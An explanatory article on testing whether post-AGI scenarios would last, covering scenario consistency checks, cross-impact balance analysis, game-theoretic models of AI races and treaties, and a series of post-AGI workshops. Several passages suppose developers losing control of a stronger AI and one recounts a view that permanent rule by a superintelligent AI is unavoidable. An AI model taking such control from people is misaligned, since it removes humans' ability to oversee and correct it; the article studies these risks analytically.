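# How to Judge Whether a Post-AGI Scenario Is Stable

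## What it means for a post-AGI scenario to be stable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A post-AGI scenario describes how the world is arranged once AGI exists, including who holds power, who owns the machines, and what people live on. It may also describe how the world got there. Scenarios range from a paragraph in a company founder's essay to detailed plans such as AI 2040's Plan A. Writers often explain why the world they describe would be good without saying whether it would last.

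A post-AGI scenario can be attractive without being stable. For example, five companies might have AGI and share it under a treaty between their home states. None may train a stronger system than the others have, inspectors visit the data centres, and a fixed part of the profits goes to every adult on earth as a yearly dividend. Nobody has to work, and no single company or government rules the rest. Many people would prefer that world to the present one, but their preference doesn't affect whether a company would break the treaty if it found a way to train a stronger system that the inspectors would miss.

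The dividend has its own weakness, which David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described in a 2025 interview with the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. Those reasons disappear once machines do the work. People whose whole income is a payment from the state can raise it only by lobbying, so Duvenaud expects many of them to become something like full-time activists. He expects politics to become less stable as a result, and governments that give citizens a real role to fall behind those that don't. Whether he is right depends on the incentives, not on the merits of dividends. He may be wrong, since a very rich state might find the dividend so cheap that nobody bothers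 to fight over it.

A *party* is anyone whose choices can upset the arrangement, such as a state, a company, a faction, a leader or an AI system. In the example, the companies and their home states are parties from the first day. The people who receive the dividend are parties only as long as they can vote, strike or revolt to some effect. An *equilibrium* is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because a driver who switches to the left alone gains nothing. An equilibrium need not be pleasant. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, and either would lose by stopping alone, though both would gain if both stopped.

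An arrangement is *stable* if the parties' incentives and ordinary shocks leave it in place over a stated period. This is a stronger condition than equilibrium. For example, five companies may all have good reason to keep a treaty today, but a single discovery in training methods may change their incentives by next spring.

### Desirable, consistent, probable, reachable, stable

People who praise or attack a scenario may have any of five properties in mind. A scenario is desirable if people would be glad to live in it, and internally consistent if all its assumptions can be true together. It is probable if it has a good chance of happening. It is reachable if a path leads to it from the present, and each step is one that some party is able to take and has reason to take. The fifth property is stability. An inconsistent scenario has probability zero and can't be reached, but for the most part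 a scenario can have any one of these properties without the others.

A scenario can be desirable but inconsistent. In one example, every person has an AI that does whatever its owner wants, and no AI ever helps anyone build a bomb. These conditions can't both hold once an owner wants help building a bomb.

A scenario can be consistent and still improbable. There is no contradiction in every nuclear-armed state handing all its computing hardware to a single United Nations agency next year, but hardly anyone would expect it. Adding detail also makes a scenario less probable, though this is harder to notice. If a scenario needs ten independent things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten do is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, even if they are all consistent with each other.

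A scenario can be probable without being reachable, because reachability, as defined here, depends on steps that somebody has reason to take. Suppose dozens of companies guard AGI systems for decades, and none of them would gain by releasing one. With so many chances for a mistake, an employee will probably let a copy out by accident. But somebody who wanted that outcome could not name any party with a reason to bring it about, and so could not plan on it.

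The five-company treaty may be reachable but unstable. While the companies are level, each has reason to sign because it fears losing the race more than it hopes to win it. But if one pulls ahead two years later, it no longer has the fear that made it sign. If the others expect this, they may refuse to sign, and then the scenario is not reachable either. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later.

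A stable scenario can be terrible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud says North Koreans would have changed their form of government long ago if they had almost any say in it. Such a regime still depends on soldiers, police and workers, any of whom might one day refuse an order. If it had AGI and machines filled all three roles, it would no longer depend on them, and nobody who wanted to change the regime would be able to.

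People can agree on how long a post-AGI world would last and still disagree about whether it would be terrible. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who sees no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligent AI, hopes it will be benevolent, and considers it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination.

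### What a claim of stability has to include

A claim that a post-AGI arrangement is stable needs to specify what stays stable and under what conditions. Ecologists ran into this problem decades ago because they used "stability" to mean many different things. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, listed six things that any statement about stability should specify: the variable of interest, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, the spatial scale and the temporal scale. The list also works well for post-AGI scenarios. In the dividend scenario, the variable might be the value of the payment or the number of independent companies, and one can hold steady while the other collapses. Grimm and Wissel also warn against inferring that a whole system is stable from one stability property in one situation. For example, ten years of inspections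 without incident would be rather weak evidence that the dividend is stable, even if they showed that the inspections were.

Whether a post-AGI scenario counts as stable depends heavily on the period considered. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, considers whether good values can survive competition with "locust-like" ones, whose holders care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith is concerned with the very long term and calls the next hundred years "up for grabs". The claim that a treaty would hold for thirty years is therefore compatible with Carlsmith's worry.

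Unlike forests, post-AGI scenarios involve parties that plan, so the ecologists' checklist needs a further entry listing those parties. Two talks at a July 2025 workshop, both summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025), show how much can depend on that list. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to reduce the protections they give their own citizens. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, a set of notes by an attendee, Schaeffer (2025), gives the steps of the argument. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. If a new technology gives an edge to institutions that limit welfare, welfare falls, even if the technology looked benign.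 Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, then used evolutionary game theory to argue that under certain conditions, for instance when only two states compete, there are equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare.

Both can be right, because a claim like "States will go on treating their citizens well" may hold for two rivals and fail for twenty. Such a claim is hard to assess without the number of rivals. Schaeffer could not tell whether MacInnes's talk was full of platitudes or plainly wrong, which is a fairly common reaction to such general claims about competition.

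A claim that a scenario is stable needs to name the shocks the scenario would survive. An election, a recession, the death of a leader, a theft of software and a much cheaper way of training AI are all ordinary events over thirty years. No arrangement survives every shock, so a claim that names none is either too strong or too vague for events to refute.

The arrangement itself may also change the parties' motives. In a passage of *A Theory of Justice* that appears in *Rawls's schematic sociology* (2008), the political philosopher John Rawls calls one conception of justice more stable than another if it generates a stronger sense of justice in those who live under it and its institutions give them weaker temptations to act unjustly. A treaty's designers could try to strengthen the sense of justice or weaken the temptations. It is unclear whether a company or an AI system can acquire anything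 like a sense of justice, so weakening the temptations is probably safer.

A scenario can be stable even if its details do not last. Suppose the treaty lets the companies train stronger systems each year once the last ones have passed inspection, ties the dividend to world output, and admits new companies on fixed terms. After fifteen years the machines, the payments and half the members may be different, but the path is stable if the procedure for changing them has held throughout. For that, the parties need reason at every stage to make the next change on the agreed terms. Such a path differs from lock-in, a state of affairs that, once in place, is very hard to change for a very long time. *Unifying the concepts of stability and resilience in ecology* (Van Meerbeek, Jucker and Svenning, 2021) found two main schools in that field, one concerned with systems close to their equilibrium and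 the other with behaviour away from it, which had developed side by side and ended up with diverging definitions. A world in which AI keeps improving looks more like a case for the second school.

### How the question became a research subject

A series of workshops on this question began on 14 July 2025 with the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop, which Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised around ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In the announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they said they hoped for insight into "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". They also asked narrower questions. Would making each AI faithful to one human solve the world's coordination problems? Are there several basins of attraction, or sets of starting points from which civilisations drift towards the same end? Do Malthusian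 conditions, in which a population grows until it uses up the resources it lives on, make it hard to preserve values that do not help anyone compete? What evidence could show which trajectory the world is on?

In the opening keynote, a shorter version of the "Can goodness compete?" talk, Carlsmith argued that power wins competitions and is different from goodness, so trading some goodness for power makes a competitor more likely to win. Enough competition might then erode leisure, care for the weak and perhaps consciousness. Carlsmith warned that all this was abstract. The classic remedy is coordination, in which the parties foresee the damage and avoid it through what Schaeffer's notes call "suitably credible and stable commitments". This remedy also depends on stability, and its chance of working was "not at all clear", according to the same notes.

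Duvenaud, one of the workshop's organisers, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". Duvenaud summarised the best plan on offer as asking the AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold, and regretted not having pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. This is one organiser's judgement of a single day, on which many of the talks ran for under ten minutes, and Duvenaud is a pessimist who puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. Still, the judgement deserves some weight because organisers have reason to talk up the results of their own workshops.

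The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, its organisers assumed that AI would be transformative and that people would be able to control or align it. They asked what would come next, including which mechanisms could redistribute economic power "in a way that is politically stable". A week after the workshop, one organiser wrote that nobody had good answers to how the world could be nice for humans, though the participants were beginning to converge on useful perspectives. A participant replied that there had been fairly little specific discussion of the economics and politics, mostly because thinking about them is nobody's job.

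A worldwide basic income would be enormously expensive today. One reader objected that a small share of the AI companies' future wealth would easily cover it. The organiser agreed that growth might pay for it but thought the timing would be a problem. Governments would have to set up the payments either before the transition, in a form that survives it, or afterwards, when the people who need the money may have little leverage.

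The organisers of the third workshop, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, were still asking "What good stable states might we hope to reach". The programme in their announcement, also titled *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, focused more on particular mechanisms: David Krueger on how to pause AGI, Seb Krier on bargaining at scale, and Sean Lavelle on military instability. Paul Christiano's title, "A typical, reasonably-good future", was the closest to a direct answer to Duvenaud's complaint.

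The later meetings seem to have softened the verdict without overturning it. The Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, the page for a related workshop, lists the path from what AI can do to what goes well for everyone among the "least explored work". In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. They agreed that civilisation still needs "a plan that actually makes sense".

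### The five tests

Anyone who proposes a post-AGI scenario can put it through five tests. The consistency test checks whether all of the scenario's assumptions can hold at once. The equilibrium test checks whether any party could do better by changing its own behaviour. The defection test compares what a party gains by breaking the arrangement while the others still keep it with what it loses once they respond. In the durability test, an analyst estimates how long the arrangement would hold under competition, slow drift and shocks. The reachability test checks whether, for every step from the present to the scenario, some party is able to take it and has reason to.

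## Testing whether a scenario's assumptions fit together

Published scenarios rarely contain outright contradictions. More often, any two of a scenario's assumptions could be true together, and the problem appears only when someone works out how they all affect one another. Suppose many companies build AGI, inspectors can verify what each company trains, and a pact limiting training holds. Having many companies makes inspection harder, and weak inspection makes the pact harder to keep. Forecasters have been developing ways to check for such problems since the late 1960s.

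### Combining factors and discarding contradictions

Forecasters usually start with critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome and could turn out more than one way. They give each factor a few possible states, such as "few" and "many" for the number of AI developers, and list every combination of one state per factor. Three factors with two states each give eight combinations, and ten such factors give 1,024. That is too many scenarios to read, so forecasters have to discard most of the combinations.

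*Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, describes a version of morphological analysis by Ritchey in which analysts judge whether each pair of states is consistent and discard combinations that contain an inconsistent pair. If every factor has two states, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations. For example, analysts who think verification can't work while governments have no access to data centres would discard 256 of the 1,024 combinations. Analysts then group the rest into a handful of scenarios and write them up. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built its 2025 AI scenarios this way and reports that the UK government did the same.

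Checking pairs works well for states that exclude each other, but less well for states that only make each other harder to maintain. Most analysts would accept the pairing of many developers with working verification, because the two can coexist for a while. They would probably also accept working verification with a lasting pact, and many developers with a lasting pact. The attractive world above would then pass the check, although nobody had asked whether the pact helps inspectors enough to make up for the burden of inspecting so many companies.

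### Cross-impact balance analysis

Cross-impact balance analysis is a method for adding up such influences. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed it in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. It descends from cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Hayward introduced in 1968. Critics faulted that earlier method for feeding rough expert opinions into elaborate calculations, whereas cross-impact balance analysis needs only addition.

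*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the procedure. Experts score how strongly each state of each factor promotes or hinders every state of the other factors. The usual scale runs from -3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct influence. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up only the scores from the states in that scenario, which gives a total for every possible state of each factor. The scenario is consistent if each factor is in the state with the highest total of that factor's possible states, or in one tied for the highest.

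In symbols, let zᵢ be the state of factor i in the scenario, and let Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) be the score that this state gives to state l of factor j. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor j and every alternative state l,

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l).

In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances can each agree with a statement, disagree with it or be indifferent. Some admire each other, and one tends to take the opposite view to another. Only two of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree.

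An analyst can also use the scores to see what an inconsistent scenario would turn into, by moving every factor that is out of place to its highest-scoring state and testing again. This may take several rounds, because each move changes the totals of other factors. Weimer-Jehle starts from a combination in which only Tom and Nancy are out of place. It settles after five rounds, by which time all five people have changed their opinions. A scenario with one or two weak assumptions may therefore end up very different from how it began.

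Real applications are much larger, typically using 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each, according to *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020). This gives thousands to billions of combinations, of which only a few pass. In the more traditional approach, a group of experts discusses the trends and designs a few plausible futures by intuition. A computer that checks every combination can find consistent futures that the group would never have thought of.

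The rule for consistency closely resembles the definition of an equilibrium in game theory. If each factor were a player and its total score were its payoff, the consistent scenarios would be exactly those in which no player could do better by changing only its own state. Just as some games have no equilibrium in which every player sticks to one move, some sets of scores have no consistent scenario, only a cycle in which the same combinations repeat.

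But a factor such as "the pact holds" sums up the decisions of many companies and governments with different interests. The scores treat all of those decisions as one thing that other factors push up or down. The factors themselves, such as whether verification works, make no choices and have nothing to gain or lose.

### A worked example

The table applies the method to the scenario with many developers, working verification and a lasting pact. The scores are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Each row shows how one factor's state affects the states of the other two.

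| | Few developers | Many developers | Verification works | Verification fails | Pact holds | Pact breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | | | +3 | -3 | +1 | -1 |
| Many developers | | | -3 | +3 | -1 | +1 |
| Verification works | 0 | 0 | | | +3 | -3 |
| Verification fails | 0 | 0 | | | -3 | +3 |
| Pact holds | 0 | 0 | +1 | -1 | | |
| Pact breaks | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | | |

We scored the assumptions this way because inspectors can watch a few large developers much more easily than many small ones, and a small group also finds it slightly easier to keep a pact. Working verification helps the pact a great deal because it exposes cheating. As long as the pact holds, it also gives inspectors some access and keeps limits on newcomers in place.

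To test the attractive combination, the analyst adds up the rows for "many developers", "verification works" and "pact holds". "Pact holds" scores -1 from the many developers and +3 from working verification, for a total of +2. "Pact breaks" totals -2, so the pact passes. The number of developers also passes, because its states tie at zero. But "verification works" scores -3 from the many developers and +1 from the pact, for a total of -2. The scenario is inconsistent because "verification fails" has a higher total, +2.

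Verification therefore changes to "fails". The state "pact holds" now receives -1 from the many developers and -3 from failed verification, so the pact breaks. All three factors are then in their highest-scoring states: many developers, failed verification and a broken pact. The attractive world has become an unregulated race in two steps, although its pact looked safe at the start.

Of the eight combinations, only one other is consistent: few developers, working verification and a pact that holds. This resembles the five-company treaty, but it passes only because of a tie. Nothing in the table keeps the number of developers small. If new companies appeared for some outside reason, such as a cheaper way of training AI, no influence in the table would reduce their number again, and the result would be the attractive combination that just failed the test.

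### The climate panel's emission scenarios

The best-known test of published scenarios with this method examined those in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) by the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Six modelling teams built the report's 40 scenarios on four storylines about the world's development. The IPCC called all 40 equally valid and gave no probabilities. It relied on the storylines to keep the assumptions consistent. For instance, it thought that rapid technological change would fit badly with low labour productivity and stagnant incomes.

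*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) used cross-impact balances to check whether the storylines' assumptions fit together. The study broke each storyline into separate judgements about how one factor influences another, rather than judging it as a whole. It then combined these judgements to examine the full range of possible combinations.

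The four storylines varied widely in consistency. Schweizer explains in *Energy Fellowship Report* that some described self-reinforcing trends that could continue for a long time, while others were "unstable, or transition" scenarios, which the world might pass through but would not settle in. On that evidence, the four storylines were not equally plausible as descriptions of the long run.

The search also found highly carbon-intensive futures that the IPCC had largely left out, with emissions that might exceed any in the published set. These futures were perfectly consistent and mostly stayed so when Schweizer changed the scores. The scenarios with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions belonged to a group called A1T, in which the world gets most of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels. Their consistency improved substantially when Schweizer gave global environmental policy a stronger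 influence on energy systems. This result shows anyone who wants a low-emission future which influence would have to become stronger. Someone who wants many AGI developers and a lasting pact could look for the equivalent, perhaps a method of inspection that works as well on a hundred companies as on five.

Later data give the study some support. *Carbon dioxide emission-intensity in climate projections* (2017) found that emissions intensity, or carbon dioxide per unit of economic output, grew faster between 2000 and 2010 than in 37 of 39 scenarios. However, it attributed the gap to unexpected economic growth in Asia and Eastern Europe, and found that the 1990s and 2000s together did not follow any one family of scenarios more closely than the others. Schweizer says the study's results anticipated reports that emissions were tracking the IPCC's highest rates. But those reports appeared between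 2006 and 2008, and Schweizer finished the thesis in 2010, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been.

Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, judged that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, and more useful when combined with techniques that ensure variety. Variety matters because the most consistent combinations may differ in only one or two factors, so a planner who took the top five might prepare for five versions of nearly the same future.

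### Limits of the method

The scores are opinions, but some of their arbitrariness does no harm. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the results unchanged, so an expert who describes every influence in strong terms reaches the same scenarios as a more cautious colleague if their scores are in the same proportions. The proportions do affect the results, and they are hard to justify. Nobody has measured whether three slight influences of +1 equal one strong influence of +3; the method assumes it by convention. Adding scores also misses cases in which one factor matters only in the presence of another, such as inspections that may do nothing for a pact unless there are penalties. Analysts can handle such cases by including more factors, but only if they notice them.

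Changing a single cell can change the result. In the worked example, a pact that holds has no influence on the number of developers, so its score for "many developers" is 0. Suppose an expert raises that score to +1 because the pact admits new companies on fixed terms. The scenario with few developers, working verification and a lasting pact then fails the test, and only the unregulated race is still consistent. Sensible experts could easily disagree about that score. An analyst should at least vary the scores, as Schweizer did, and report which conclusions still hold.

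A scenario can also be consistent without being stable. In *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’*, Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019) used made-up scores for trade, security and economic performance, and found that four of 36 combinations were consistent. They then let disturbances push factors into states that scored up to three points lower, and checked where the system settled. The four scenarios merged into two groups, one with a stagnant economy and nationalist trade, the other with moderate growth and more open trade. The world could move back and forth between scenarios in the same group. A disturbance of one point was enough to move the world out of one of the four, which had free trade and a moderate security stance. They call a state metastable if it survives only disturbances below some threshold, and this describes the tied scenario in the worked example well.

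Forecasters do not seem to have applied cross-impact balances to a post-AGI world yet. The closest recent case is the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), which covers possible states of the world in 2040. Its 11 factors have 45 possible states in total, which give 4.05 million combinations. The institute describes the very few that pass the consistency rule as "stable states that could persist over the long term". Some of them may persist, but the rule alone does not account for how long a combination would last or whether it would survive a shock.

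The method also doesn't give probabilities. The share of starting combinations that lead to a consistent scenario can't be read as that scenario's probability, because the share depends on how the analyst adjusts the factors. In the worked example, seven of the eight combinations end in the unregulated race if the analyst moves all the misplaced factors at once. If the analyst moves only the most badly misplaced factor each time, four end there and four end in the lasting pact. Weimer-Jehle allows both procedures, and they always agree on which scenarios are consistent, but the scores don't determine which procedure is closer to how the world changes.

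The lack of probabilities matters most to people who want to avoid disasters. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities are problematic for risk assessment, where an estimate may be too high but should not be too low. An inconsistent combination can still happen for a year or two, and in a world with AGI, a year of broken verification might do permanent damage. An analyst who discards every inconsistent scenario would miss that risk.

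A consistent scenario may also give nobody a motive to comply. In the worked example, the +3 from working verification to a lasting pact reflects a judgment that companies keep their promises when inspectors would catch them cheating. Whether they do depends on three things the table leaves out: what a company could gain from a secret training run, how likely the inspectors are to find it, and what the other companies would do next.

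## Testing whether each party is already doing its best

The equilibrium test covers the companies and governments whose choices keep the pact going. The analyst lists these parties, what each could do and what each wants. Then, for each party, the analyst holds the others' choices fixed and looks for a change that would get that party more of what it wants. Scenario scrutiny, which means testing a plan by writing a story in which it succeeds, includes the same check on the world the story describes.

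In the five-company treaty, each company can comply, secretly train a stronger system, leave openly or ask its government to renegotiate. Suppose a company wants profit and doesn't want to fall behind. If the other four comply, a secret training run might put it a year ahead, so the scenario must explain why it wouldn't start one. A heavy fine would be enough, and so would its directors' fear of losing control of the new system. A scenario fails the test if it needs a party to ignore an incentive and doesn't explain why it would. A company that understands how much is at stake may want the lead even more, so a scenario can't explain compliance just by saying that the companies understand the stakes by then.

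### One treaty in two games

Game theorists use four payoffs to describe the choice between keeping and breaking an agreement. R, the reward, is what each side gets if both keep it. T, the temptation, is what a side gets by breaking it while the other keeps it. S, the sucker's payoff, is what a side gets by keeping it while the other breaks it. P, the punishment, is what each side gets if both break it.

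Suppose states A and B sign a treaty not to train stronger AI. In each cell below, A's payoff comes before B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the treaty | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the treaty | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. If B keeps the treaty, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking it either way, and so does B. Both therefore break the treaty and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it. Trust doesn't help, because A gains by breaking the treaty even when A is certain that B will keep it.

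Now suppose that a state training a stronger system in secret runs a serious risk of losing control of it. The temptation falls from 5 to 2, and nothing else changes.

| Stag hunt | B keeps the treaty | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the treaty | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A breaks it | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is now a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Since R is greater than T, neither state gains by being the only one to cheat, so the treaty is an equilibrium. If both cheat, that is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects the other to cheat gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying.

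The treaty is fragile because it depends on what each state expects of the other. A does best by keeping it only if A thinks the probability that B will keep it is at least (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)). With the numbers in the table, that threshold is 50%. If complying alone were worse for A, so that S fell to −3, A would need to be 80% sure, and a false rumour of a secret data centre could be enough to end the treaty.

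### The dispute over which game the AI race is

People who oppose a pause in AI development often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a state a few months behind on AGI might never catch up, which would make any arms control agreement very unstable. Hunter Ash argued that AGI differs from nuclear weapons, which a state can build without using. A state that has given up AGI can't retaliate if its rival builds it in secret, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

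The essay replies with a simple model. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W. Losing control of the winning AI, which happens with probability q, is a loss of D for everyone. If nobody builds, nobody gains or loses, so R is zero. A state that builds alone gets T = (1 − q)W − qD. A pause is an equilibrium when T is below zero, which happens when q is above W / (W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

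The harm from losing the race to a rival does not affect the crossover, because the equilibrium test assumes the rival keeps pausing, and a rival that isn't racing can't win. This answers Ash's argument as he put it, but the fear of losing still affects how sure each state must be that the other will pause. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each state needs to be about 44% sure. If losing is three times as bad, each needs to be about 62% sure. The requirement is much stricter near the crossover. At an 11% chance of doom, each state would need to be 90% sure even if losing were only as bad as winning is good.

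The essay cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, as evidence that decision-makers take doom seriously enough. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, as in the essay's example, a probability of exactly 10% is on the boundary between the two games. Amodei and Musk also run companies, while a treaty depends on what governments believe. One reader added that a leader might expect a successful AI to cure ageing. That would raise W, so a pause would become an equilibrium only at a higher probability of doom.

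Other models also make the answer depend on how the shared danger compares with the prize. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single round between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most growth but both choose sabotage. Later versions add destabilising new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, all of which make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes shared risks that build up over time. Under standard investment theory, great uncertainty should make states wait. To explain why they accelerate instead, Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race as a preemption game, in which waiting risks letting a rival move first.

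### A race between two states

Abraham, Kavner and Moon turn this comparison into a formula in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report from the research organisation RAND. Two states each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and get a payoff A, while the other gets a smaller payoff B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but a state that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has only a chance x, below one half. If either accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe lowers both states' payoffs by c.

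Accelerating alone raises a state's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), minus a cost c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, the game has the form of a stag hunt. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 2.4. With a cost of 2, a state gets 6.4 by accelerating alone (the temptation) and 6 if both stay at the baseline (the reward), so both accelerate. With a cost of 3, the temptation falls to 5.4, and a joint decision to stay at the baseline can hold.

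Abraham and colleagues then let the race run over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI, and the states collect interim returns from ordinary AI. Each gets C if both stay at the baseline, while a state that accelerates alone gets F. If each state picks one pace and sticks to it, the baseline is an equilibrium when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

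In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating gains 0.4 on balance. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, the left side is about 0.04. The baseline then holds as long as it yields 0.05 more per round than accelerating alone, perhaps because a slower developer has fewer accidents. At a 50% chance per round, the baseline would have to yield more than 0.4 extra. An agreement that rests on interim returns therefore gets weaker as AGI becomes more likely each round.

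Interim returns can also break an agreement that would otherwise hold. With a cost of 3, the states would stay at the baseline in a single round. But when each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, an extra 0.1 per round from accelerating is enough to break the equilibrium. This seems more likely for companies, since a faster developer can sell better products sooner. A scenario writer who says that fear of catastrophe will keep companies from accelerating should therefore say what those companies give up each year by going slowly.

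Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that the second state to accelerate adds no further risk, so once one has started, the other may as well follow. If the second added another 3 to the shared cost, it would do better to stay at the baseline whatever its rival did, and there would be no race. The model also assumes that the states agree about the danger. If one thought the cost was 3 and the other thought it was 2, the optimist would accelerate, and the pessimist, expecting this, would accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues list both among the assumptions that future work could change.

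The value of a lead is just as uncertain. A lead of a few months may be worth a great deal or little, depending on whether the leader can use it to stay ahead. RAND researchers have built a separate model of two competing economies to find out when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. They see a danger both in overreacting to a lead that will pass and in overlooking the conditions that would make it last.

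### How a race wears away safety

A scenario without a treaty can also be an equilibrium, and a dangerous one. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety each team would give up in a race they all have to enter. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is a success with probability equal to the winner's s, and a disaster otherwise.

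A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, which is higher when skill counts for more relative to cutting corners. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering safety only adds risk. The two effects balance at s = µ / (en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with µ.

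The model's most surprising result is about information. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes risks. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The runner-up can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by at least the gap in their capabilities. The leader can deter this only by lowering its own safety level to the gap divided by the enmity between the teams. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The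 leader would have been more careful if it had not known that its rival was so close.

More information can sometimes reduce the danger. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is always safest, but when enmity is low and skill counts for little, full information can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability. They also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to agree to stop racing. Inspectors who check whether companies obey a limit provide different information from a public ranking of who is ahead. A scenario with rankings but no limit might be more dangerous than one with neither.

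### Coalitions and factions

An agreement among more than two parties needs more trust. If a treaty works only when all five companies keep it, and a company thinks each of the other four is 90% likely to keep it, the chance that all four do is about 66%.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models any number of states and private laboratories, with new ones joining over time. Young argues that all of them can cooperate indefinitely if the benefits of pooled knowledge are large enough, verification is affordable, and punishments are credible. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for games in which everyone can see what everyone else does, but audits in Young's model catch only 80% of cheating. The three conditions are a useful checklist, but they don't yet show that this cooperation would last.

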